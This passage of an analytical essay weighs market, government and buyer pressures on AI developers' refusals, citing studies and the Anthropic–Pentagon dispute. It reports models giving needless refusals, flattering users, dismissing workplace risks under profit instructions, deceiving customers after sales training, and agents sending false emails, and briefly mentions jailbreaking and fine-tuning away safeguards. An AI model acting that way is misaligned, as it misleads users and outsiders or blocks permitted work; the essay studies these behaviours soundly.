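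The motive participants were asked to play made almost no difference to their ratings overall. Where it did matter, people playing a malicious user reacted worse to a refusal than people playing an innocent one. That doesn't fit well with Pasch's idea that users accept refusals when they can see the reason. But these participants were acting, and the researchers couldn't check how well they stayed in their roles. Someone who really wants to hurt people, or who is ashamed of having asked, might react differently.

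Users like partial compliance, which is awkward for Anthropic because it wants Claude to refuse openly. They probably like it partly because they don't realise that the AI has refused. If the boiler salesman got a vague letter that never quite mentioned the fault, he might think the AI was a poor writer and add the lie himself.

### How many of the refusals protected anybody?

Many of the refusals in Pasch's data protected nobody, so the results don't show that users object to AI protecting other people. The moderation tool hadn't flagged 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, and the unflagged ones included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in games.

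Some of the unflagged refusals were correct. The tool could easily miss the boiler letter, since a letter about a warranty looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the warranty covers. The tool also flags sexual content and self-harm, so some refusals of flagged requests didn't protect a third party. The 8% therefore mixes refusals that protected a third party, refusals meant to protect the user, and refusals that were wrong. We can't tell from these data how users respond to the first kind alone.

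Mistaken refusals are a common complaint elsewhere too. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the policies of 14 online AI tools and what their users wrote on Reddit. Moderation blocked a lot of malicious material, but users were often frustrated when it went wrong and when they couldn't get help afterwards. The policies usually didn't explain clearly how to appeal. Malfunctions in the 1974 seat-belt interlock annoyed drivers in a similar way.

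The models in Pasch's data are now several generations old, and the way models refuse has changed. Anthropic, for example, now treats needless caution as a fault. If newer models make fewer needless refusals, the average penalty for refusing may be smaller today, but we can't tell from Pasch's data.

Arena visitors also aren't typical buyers. They don't pay, they don't know which model they are judging, and some probably type provocative requests to see what happens. They judge answers only as users, much as people in the early surveys about self-driving cars responded only as passengers. They aren't asked which answer they would want an angry neighbour to get.

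Some users would benefit from an AI that doesn't protect others. Scientific American describes experiments in which people could earn more by misreporting a die roll or their income. When they delegated the reporting to an AI by giving it a goal, such as making money or being honest, dishonesty rose to 88%. A few people told the AI outright to cheat, but more set a goal that rewarded cheating. One told it to do what it thought was right, but added that they wouldn't mind a bit more money.

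The boiler salesman could do the same by asking for "a letter that closes the sale". He wouldn't have to lie or ask the assistant to lie. An assistant that asked whether the warranty really covered the fault would spoil this, so he has a reason to prefer one that doesn't ask. But the experiments show how people use an AI that goes along with them, and they don't measure how many would stop using one that didn't.

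### Taking risky requests to a weaker model

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same website, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect competition between developers. They built a discrete choice model, a statistical tool for inferring what people value from their choices, on the assumption that they pick whichever option is worth most to them. Here, people choose whether to make a risky request and which model gives the best answer, knowing that a model may refuse.

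Suppose, using invented figures, that a good model's answer is worth 10 to a user, a weaker model's answer is worth 6, and a refusal is worth nothing. Neither model refuses safe requests, so the good model is better for those. If the good model refuses 60% of risky requests and the weaker one refuses 10%, a risky request is worth an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 with the good model and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 with the weaker one. The user would do best to use the good model for most things and the weaker one for risky requests.

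Kireyev and Vitorino found that, in the market they modelled, proprietary models, whose developers don't release the model files, gave better answers and had larger market shares but also refused more often. Those refusals let lower-quality open models compete for risky requests. That advantage could shrink if every developer had to follow the same rules.

The researchers calculated these market shares from Arena visitors' votes, not from sales. Visitors don't choose which two models answer them, so the researchers inferred which models they would choose if they could.

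If users do behave this way, a refusal often just moves the request to a weaker model. How much the refusal helps an outsider then depends on the harm. Almost any model can write a misleading letter about a boiler, so refusing to write one does very little for the customer who would receive it. An attack on a hospital's computers takes more skill, and someone who has to rely on a weaker model is more likely to fail.

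### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI can also hold back approval. After a quarrel, a user may want to hear that he was right, even though a more candid answer would be better for the friend he hurt. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy."

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

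The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with either a flattering or a critical AI about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
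|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the same source for advice. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so they weren't choosing between two products. But training models on ratings like these will tend to make the models more flattering.

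The study comes closer than the Arena data to measuring harm to outsiders, because each dispute involved another person. But it measured what participants intended to do, and nobody asked the other person what happened next. When participants wrote to that person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones. However, writing an apology for researchers is easier than making one to a friend.

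It also isn't clear that every missing apology harmed someone. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had already judged that the character the participant played was at fault. In the real conflicts, no one had heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so.

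The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Users who get such a reply can't easily tell that anything is missing, whereas they would notice a refusal.

### What people use and pay for

If refusals put people off as much as the Arena results suggest, stricter models should struggle to charge more than lenient ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, and found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. Yet *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on OpenRouter and found that closed models handled about 70% of the volume over the year to November 2025, though the share of open models had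 grown to about a third by the end of that year.

If closed models cost ten times as much as open ones and handled 70% of the text, they would receive about 96% of spending (7 / 7.3). Prices vary too much between models for this to be exact. But users of OpenRouter, who can switch models easily, evidently spend far more on the closed models, which Kireyev and Vitorino found to be stricter.

They may be paying for closed models' reliability or ease of use rather than their strictness, and most users rarely run into a refusal. In Pasch's data, only 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals. If each one lowers the chance of winning by 37 points, refusing at that rate lowers a model's average chance of winning by 0.027 × 37, or about one point. A novelist who writes about murder could get an ethical refusal every day, while a programmer may go for months without one and have no reason to care about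 a model's policy.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports similar results from a survey in late 2025. Its 388 responses came mainly through technology forums on Reddit, so the respondents were keener on AI than most people. Of the 170 answers about AI's most frustrating limitation, 38 were about made-up facts and 26 about censorship, including refusals of reasonable requests. Only five were about flattery, as we might expect if people mostly enjoy it.

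Complaints about censorship fell disproportionately on ChatGPT and Claude, yet both ranked in the top three for satisfaction, at 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 3.50. Only Grok's users rated content policy as their most important reason for choosing their model. But there were only 26 of them, so this hints that some people look for fewer restrictions but doesn't show how many do.

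Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a much more representative survey of 5,119 American adults. Of these, 44% had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude (The Next Web, 2026). If people chose an AI mainly for refusing less, Grok's share should be much closer to ChatGPT's. Claude's low figure doesn't show that strictness drives people away either, since ChatGPT drew the same complaints and had seven times as many users.

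In Awan and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents who gave full details used at least two AI models, and more than half used at least three. A developer therefore loses less business by refusing a request, because the user can take that request elsewhere and come back for the next. Each refusal also protects other people less, because the user can easily try another model in a new browser tab.

The survey also asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and another 14% said they would stop using AI tools. It did not ask what they would do if ChatGPT refused more often, or what discount would make up for that.

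### Models with the refusals removed

Users who want no refusals at all can also download an open-weight model and alter it themselves, or download a version that someone else has already altered to remove refusals. These users are hard to count because a model running on somebody's own computer needn't leave a record with any company. OpenRouter's figures cover only the requests that pass through its service. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, since one person may download a model and forget about it while another uses it to run a website for thousands of people.

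Much of the demand for unrestricted AI probably has nothing to do with hurting anyone. Aubakirova and colleagues were struck by the popularity of roleplay, which in their study includes games, interactive fiction and adult material. People who want these may look for a permissive model because a stricter one interrupts the story.

But a few malicious users could do a lot of damage, since one fraudster with an obedient model can write to thousands of people. The fraudster also has more reason than the novelist to seek out an obedient model. Speed warnings have the same weakness with frequent speeders.

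## Do companies and governments pay for AI with limits on its use?

In 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier because the company wouldn't lift two limits on how the military could use Claude. Members of the public then signed up for Claude in large numbers. The two reactions don't necessarily conflict as evidence of whether limits sell, because the people signing up were rewarding limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude rather than on their own.

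### The Pentagon's objection

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

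After months of talks failed, President Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic in February 2026 of endangering national security. The Pentagon ended the contract and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a move that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented. Trump also banned the government from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company.

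The Pentagon thinks a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful uses of what it sells. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of it, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they depend on it, and a model that refuses in the middle of an operation could get people killed.

Anthropic argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is partly a judgement about its own product. It also said that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. That is a moral judgement about what a government should do with a product that works, so the Pentagon's objection to a veto applies more strongly here. But legislators wrote many surveillance laws when watching everybody would have taken more staff than any agency could hire, so "lawful" surveillance may now include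 practices they never considered.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon and said it kept similar limits. If so, the Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about who had final authority over them. A limit that follows existing law forbids only what is already illegal, whereas Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to legal uses.

The Pentagon had also bought Claude, and Anthropic's guardrails evidently hadn't prevented that sale. Hegseth acted later, after the Pentagon wanted the guardrails removed and Anthropic refused.

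### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The courts disagreed:

| | San Francisco, August 2026 | Washington, DC, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A federal trial judge, Rita Lin | A federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Was the label lawful? | No, it was retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety | Yes, it was reasonable and not retaliation |
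| What follows | The government can't enforce that label, the government-wide ban or the order to contractors | The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

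Together, the rulings let a defence contractor use Claude for payroll but not for its Pentagon work. After the September decision, Anthropic said it was considering whether to ask the full appeals court to review the case.

Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it is suing over the label and so has reason to emphasise the damage. But even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the Pentagon contract. If the claim is roughly right, most of the loss came from the label rather than the lost contract, and the label could drive away customers who had no objection to the limits. An ordinary buyer that dislikes a product just buys another one. The dispute is therefore better evidence of the risk of angering a powerful government than of how much business a company loses by keeping limits.

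### Customers who rewarded limits on somebody else

After the dispute became public, Claude's app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up each day. The number of people deleting ChatGPT also jumped. These changes were the most visible sign so far that a refusal could attract customers.

The refusal was only one possible cause. Claude was already growing, and Anthropic had been advertising it. Many people also first heard of Claude because of the public fight with the president. Some of them may have downloaded it out of curiosity, or because they disliked Trump, without having a view on autonomous weapons.

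The deletions of ChatGPT are harder to explain by an advertisement for Claude, because people can try Claude without removing ChatGPT from their phones. At least some of those who removed it were probably objecting to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

A company can keep nearly all its users even when deletions jump sharply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 ChatGPT users deletes the app on an ordinary day, and that this rises to 4 in 1,000 every day for a week. The extra loss is 3 × 7 = 21 users in 1,000, or about 2%, and some of them will come back.

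There is little public evidence on how many of the people who joined Claude that spring were still using it months later. Chart rankings don't measure this, because they depend on recent downloads and can fall even if everyone who downloaded the app still uses it. Sign-ups don't measure it either, because they include people who try a product once. In Pew's 2026 survey, seven times as many American adults had used ChatGPT as Claude, so Claude could have doubled its audience and still been far behind.

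These customers also gave up very little. Somebody who uses Claude to plan meals will never ask it to fly a drone, so the limits don't restrict them. A limit on domestic surveillance also protects them, because they are among the people the government might watch. They are like the man in the table when everybody else's car has the safety feature and he doesn't have to buy it. A limit on their own requests might have had the opposite effect, since visitors to Chatbot Arena rarely chose an answer that refused them.

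Still, the reaction shows that a developer's conduct towards outsiders can win it customers if enough people hear about it. Here, a president's attack on the developer drew attention to that conduct. Carmakers that fitted softer bonnets to protect pedestrians never got that kind of publicity.

### "Any lawful Government purpose"

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, tried to write a similar demand into ordinary contracts. In March 2026 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause for contracts that involve AI. Burr & Forman noted in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* that the draft came soon after the order to stop using Anthropic's technology.

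The draft gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also stated that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. If the boiler firm's owner wrote the same rule into her contract, her AI supplier couldn't rely on its usage policy to refuse a lawful request from her salesmen.

However, the draft didn't require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A supplier would presumably have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked certain requests, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. The distinction is awkward because developers also train models to refuse in line with their policies. An agency and a supplier could also have agreed on different terms for a particular order.

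GSA did want some guardrails. The same draft required suppliers to tell the government within seven days if they found that a change had weakened a system's guardrails in ways that affected lawful use. A buyer can reasonably want this notice and still object to refusals, because some guardrails protect the agency, for instance by stopping an AI from deleting its files, and others protect people the agency might act against.

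After suppliers objected to much of the draft, including its ban on foreign components, GSA published a new version on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that this version dropped the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. It let the government use the AI only for the purposes and work described in the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the licence covered only the commercially available features needed for that work.

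The June version was stricter about political bias. The March draft had called for "commercial efforts" by suppliers to follow a set of "unbiased AI principles", while the June version required them to ensure that their systems complied. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could cause problems for AI with built-in safety policies, and advised contractors to record government-related questions that a model declined to answer.

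GSA then issued a final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause's main terms and does not mention the "any lawful" licence returning. The final clause drops most of the language about unbiased principles and instead requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It keeps the seven-day notice about weakened guardrails. GSA still plans formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, so the terms could change again.

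The final clause overrides any supplier policies or terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so suppliers' own limits aren't entirely safe. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final wording leaves less room for political abuse than earlier drafts did. But he thought an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor".

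GSA seems to have retreated because its suppliers complained, with little sign that it came to see refusals as desirable. It wanted products that companies already sell to everyone else, and many of these have built-in limits. That gives developers some bargaining power if enough of them keep similar limits. If one large developer had offered a model without limits, GSA would have had less reason to give way. A mining company's five-star rule for its vehicles probably made them a little safer for pedestrians, though unintentionally. The March draft could have had the opposite effect on AI by giving every company that sells to the government a reason to build a version that refuses less.

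### What business buyers mean by safety

Companies often say that safety matters when they choose AI. Menlo Ventures (2024) surveyed 600 American business technology buyers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* and found that they cited security and safety about as often as price as reasons for switching models. Menlo isn't a neutral source, because it has invested in Anthropic, which markets itself partly on safety.

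The larger problem is that "security and safety" can mean several things. A bank that worries about security usually wants to stop its AI from leaking customers' records or giving advice that gets the bank sued. These failures hurt the bank, so it has a commercial reason to pay to prevent them, and its customers benefit as a by-product. The survey doesn't show whether the bank would pay for an AI that refused to help it do something profitable and legal that would harm a stranger.

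Companies' choices suggest that safeguards seldom decide which model they use. Many American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models, which are often much cheaper than closed ones. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

A lack of refusals is not one of those attractions. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints may never see it refuse anything. But a company can alter a model it has downloaded, so for a low price it gets a product whose limits it can largely set itself, and many buyers seem comfortable with that.

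### One model in two versions

Some customers have good reasons to want help that would be dangerous to give to others. For example, a company that tests hospitals' computer systems for weaknesses needs an AI that can find ways to break in.

In November 2026, Anthropic tried to deal with this by releasing one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This avoids much of the problem in Anthropic's thought experiment about a million people sending the same message, because some of the honest senders can now prove who they are.

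The arrangement reduces what honest buyers lose when an AI protects outsiders. The security company applies once and can then do its work, and most other customers never notice the limits. The arrangement resembles the restraints on drivers that have lasted, which either allow an override or apply to people who have given cause for them. Here, though, every customer starts with the restraint and only a selected few get the override.

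Relying on vetting also adds risks. A vetted organisation may have a dishonest employee or lose its passwords, and the vetting gives Anthropic a good deal of power over who can do certain kinds of research. Small laboratories may find it harder to qualify than famous ones.

Purchases of Fable don't show that customers prefer its safeguards, because those customers can't simply choose Mythos instead. A better test would be to offer both to the same low-risk customers and see how much of a discount they wanted for taking Fable. Anthropic can't run that test without giving Mythos, the less restricted version, to people it hasn't vetted.

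### Asking an AI to maximise profit

A company can also weaken an AI's concern for outsiders without meaning to. Businesses usually give a model standing instructions about its job, and these often mention the company's goals. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested what happens when the goal is profit.

Eight AI models each acted as a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer and reviewed documents with ambiguous warning signs. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a company expert noted that they were still below the regulatory threshold. Each model did this both with no particular objective and with an instruction to maximise the company's profitability. That instruction came with a warning that needless alarms and missed risks were both mistakes.

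With the profit instruction, the share of answers that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Over 3,600 trials, these differences are far too large to be due to chance. The models nearly always acknowledged the risk in their reasoning, but with the profit instruction they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it and less often argued that an investigation would be cheaper than an accident.

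In a follow-up with four of the models, telling them to maximise growth or efficiency had a similar effect to telling them to maximise profit. Telling them to focus on safety made almost no difference. In the main experiment, two models shifted by more than 15 points, while three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed.

Most of the people at risk in these documents were outsiders, such as workers and customers. The board also lost out, since directors would generally want to hear about accidents before somebody died. A model that keeps warning about accidents protects both the company and outsiders, so a sensible board might pay extra for it.

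Buyers can't easily see which models do this. The boiler firm's owner could tell her assistant to maximise profit and never learn that it had stopped mentioning a pattern of faults. She would notice only that it raised fewer concerns. The experiment used fictional documents chosen because a competent person could have read them either way. Every model warned about clear dangers, but many real warnings are ambiguous at first.

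### Training models to win customers

In that experiment, the company using the AI gave the instruction. A seller could also train a model on whatever wins the most business. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, in sales, elections and social media.

For the sales task, a model read a real product description and wrote competing pitches. Another AI model, playing 20 different customers, commented on each pitch and chose one. The researchers trained the first model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks used candidates' biographies and news articles instead of product descriptions.

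The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These figures sound worse than they are, because they describe relative increases in behaviour that was mostly rare. The table gives the share of messages that an AI judge flagged before and after the training that used customers' comments:

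| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

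The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Disinformation on social media rose by a large amount for Qwen but fell for Llama. Still, nine of the ten rates went up, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

The abstract also combines results from different experiments. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama after the simpler training, which raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14% rise in misrepresentation came from the other kind of training, where the sales gain was 5.9%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that the trained model won about 56% of its contests with the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie, not that it sold 6.3% more products.

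Deception also probably didn't win customers over. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about half under the simpler training, but its success with customers barely changed. When real people compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's 56.2% of the time. The training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but too few were misleading to account for most of the difference. The misleading pitches may be a by-product of learning to sound enthusiastic. In one example, the trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone.

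It hardly matters to the boiler firm's customers whether the lie closed the sale. If developers improve sales assistants by rewarding the ones that sell most, some assistants may become slightly less honest without anyone choosing that. A firm that buys such an assistant sees the sales figures but may never check each claim the assistant makes. Both models in the experiment were small and are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how much this would affect the best current systems.

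In newer simulations, AI agents were deceptive without special training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. A classifier labeled 12.6% of their 2,583 emails misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low or after receiving one themselves. More capable models were no more honest than weaker ones. The study tested only one competitive setting, with no human participants.

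*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested whether warranties would stop AI sellers from deceiving buyers in a simulated market. The sellers often deceived buyers when only their reputations were at stake. Warranties almost eliminated the deception, even when the sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts. In a price war, though, sellers with warranties deceived buyers about as much as those without them.

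## Which of these levers could work for AI?

A developer that wants its AI to protect outsiders can train it to do so without waiting for a rating or a law, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do to some extent. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), another Forethought paper, discusses whether such a choice can last in a competitive market. The paper uses "character" to mean an AI's stable habits of behaviour, such as how honest or obedient it is, including habits that come from filters and instructions the developer adds to the model.

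### Will competition undo a developer's choices?

One argument that competition will weaken AI's protection of other people is that developers need customers, money and the goodwill of governments, so AI that buyers dislike will lose ground to AI that they like. Competition may push developers to make every leading model do whatever the user asks, drop refusals for customers such as armies, and perhaps flatter people. Or developers may let each customer adjust the AI's character, in which case a salesman who wants an obliging AI can choose one. Users who can't adjust it can split a task into harmless-looking parts, trick the model into ignoring its training (jailbreaking), or retrain it (fine-tuning).

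MacAskill and Davidson accept much of this but think competition leaves developers some room to choose. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same industry, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently. MacAskill and Davidson also expect only a handful of companies to lead, and think AI may advance too quickly for the market to eliminate choices that cost a company only a little. Spending on OpenRouter fits this view, since most of it goes to closed models, which refuse more. But open-weight models, which have fewer limits, trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

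Some changes would also cost a developer almost no revenue and could do a lot of good. Constitutional crises are so rare that hardly anyone will choose an AI for how it behaves in one, although its behaviour could matter enormously. Few users will switch to another AI over a mild annoyance such as the flood warning.

In an invented example, a developer has a million users, and each restraint drives away a fixed share of those who run into it. The share is 1% if switching is a nuisance, perhaps because a company has connected the AI to all its files, and 10% if users can simply open a rival in another browser tab.

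| Restraint | Users who run into it in a year | Customers lost if 1% leave | Customers lost if 10% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help plan a coup | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 1 |
| Refusing to write lies to customers | 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Refusing to take the user's side in quarrels | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

If each user pays $20 a month, refusing to write lies costs the developer at most 2,000 × $240 = $480,000 a year, or 0.2% of its revenue. The developer could easily absorb that loss, and might recover some of it from employers like the boiler firm's owner. Being candid about quarrels could cost 5% of revenue, which is enough for a rival to notice. So the argument about competition is strongest for flattery and weakest for rare emergencies.

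The averages make restraint look easier than it is. A salesman whose AI refuses him every week is much more likely to leave than one who is refused once, so a developer that sells mainly to sales teams would lose far more than 0.2%. Losing the coup plotter to another AI costs the developer only $240 a year, but it doesn't stop him from planning the coup.

MacAskill and Davidson also argue that early products will shape what people expect. If the first widely used AI systems have ethical commitments, the public may be horrified by one that helps with wrongdoing, but people will see a refusal as a fault if they are used to systems that help with anything legal. They point out that attitudes to nuclear power and facial recognition have changed a great deal. Their argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether people who start with a strict AI mind refusals less later.

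### Ratings for companies, and for models

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a star rating for AI developers. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute hopes that comparable grades will put companies' reputations at stake and so offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety.

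The AI Safety Index grades companies, whereas Euro NCAP grades cars. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the index's grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. They therefore don't help a buyer choose between two models from the same developer.

They also don't show how well a company protects outsiders. The grade for "current harms" draws on nine indicators. Three mainly concern outsiders: whether AI-made content carries a detectable mark, whether the developer stops customers from training away its safeguards, and how it handles military work. One concerns users' privacy. The other five, which are four sets of safety benchmarks and the company's record of incidents, mix harm to users with harm to everyone else. One of the institute's reviewers called the result "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

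Benchmarks for individual models are closer to crash tests. Stanford HAI's yearly review, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), describes AILuminate, a benchmark that gives models grades such as "Good" and "Very Good". Several leading models earned those grades on ordinary requests, but every model did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) covers a newer project that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. The project found that open-weight models were the least safe.

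A test of restraint needs innocent requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks. Testers could pair the boiler salesman's letter with the novelist's and give credit only to models that handle both well. Developers would also have to publish the results. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report how capable their models are, but few report results from safety or fairness tests.

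Merging the scores, as Euro NCAP did in 2009, is possible in principle. The Future of Life Institute already averages each company's six grades but sets no minimum for any of them, so Anthropic has a C+ overall despite a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks. No company would get an overall C if that required at least a C− in every area.

But adding minimums to this index probably wouldn't change much. Euro NCAP's merger worked because carmakers already wanted five stars. AI developers compete over capability rankings, and the institute used one, from the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, to help choose which companies to grade. Ethical refusals rarely win on that site, so its ranking gives developers a reason to refuse less. The equivalent of the 2009 change would be a capability ranking that a model could top only if it also passed a test of how it treats outsiders. The people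 who run a popular ranking would have to want this, and a developer that did badly could advertise its place in a different ranking.

In The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier proposed a counterpart of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety for technologies such as AI. It would test products and publish results vivid enough to change what people buy, and it could start work sooner than a new government agency. His plan relies on consumers who are willing to pay for safer products, so tests of a feature that protects only strangers would have to influence large buyers, insurers or lawmakers instead.

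### Who could play the part of the fleets?

The US government buys enough AI to influence what developers sell, but it has mostly pushed against AI that protects other people over its user, even though it dropped its proposed ban on refusals. Hospitals, banks and other governments are better candidates. A bank answers to regulators for what its staff do to customers, so it has much the same reason as the boiler firm's owner to want a careful assistant.

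Companies that rent out other developers' models could reach more buyers. Thousands of businesses get their AI through cloud services such as Microsoft's. If a cloud company listed only models that met a minimum standard for protecting outsiders, its customers would get safer models without having thought about it, just as BHP's drivers got softer bonnets. But the cloud company would risk losing customers to a service that listed everything.

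Business buyers are paying more attention to responsible AI. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no policy on it fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. In the same survey, 36% said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, had influenced them. But a company can manage its AI in an orderly way and still use a model that writes misleading letters. The most common obstacle to responsible AI, named by 59%, was a lack of knowledge. BHP's buyers could require "five stars" in a contract without understanding crash testing, but AI buyers have no comparably simple rating to require. A tax break like Denmark's for safer cars would also need a trusted score.

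### Insurers back away

Liability insurance matters directly to outsiders because it pays when a company injures them. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies used to cover losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded those losses. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional clauses to exclude such losses.

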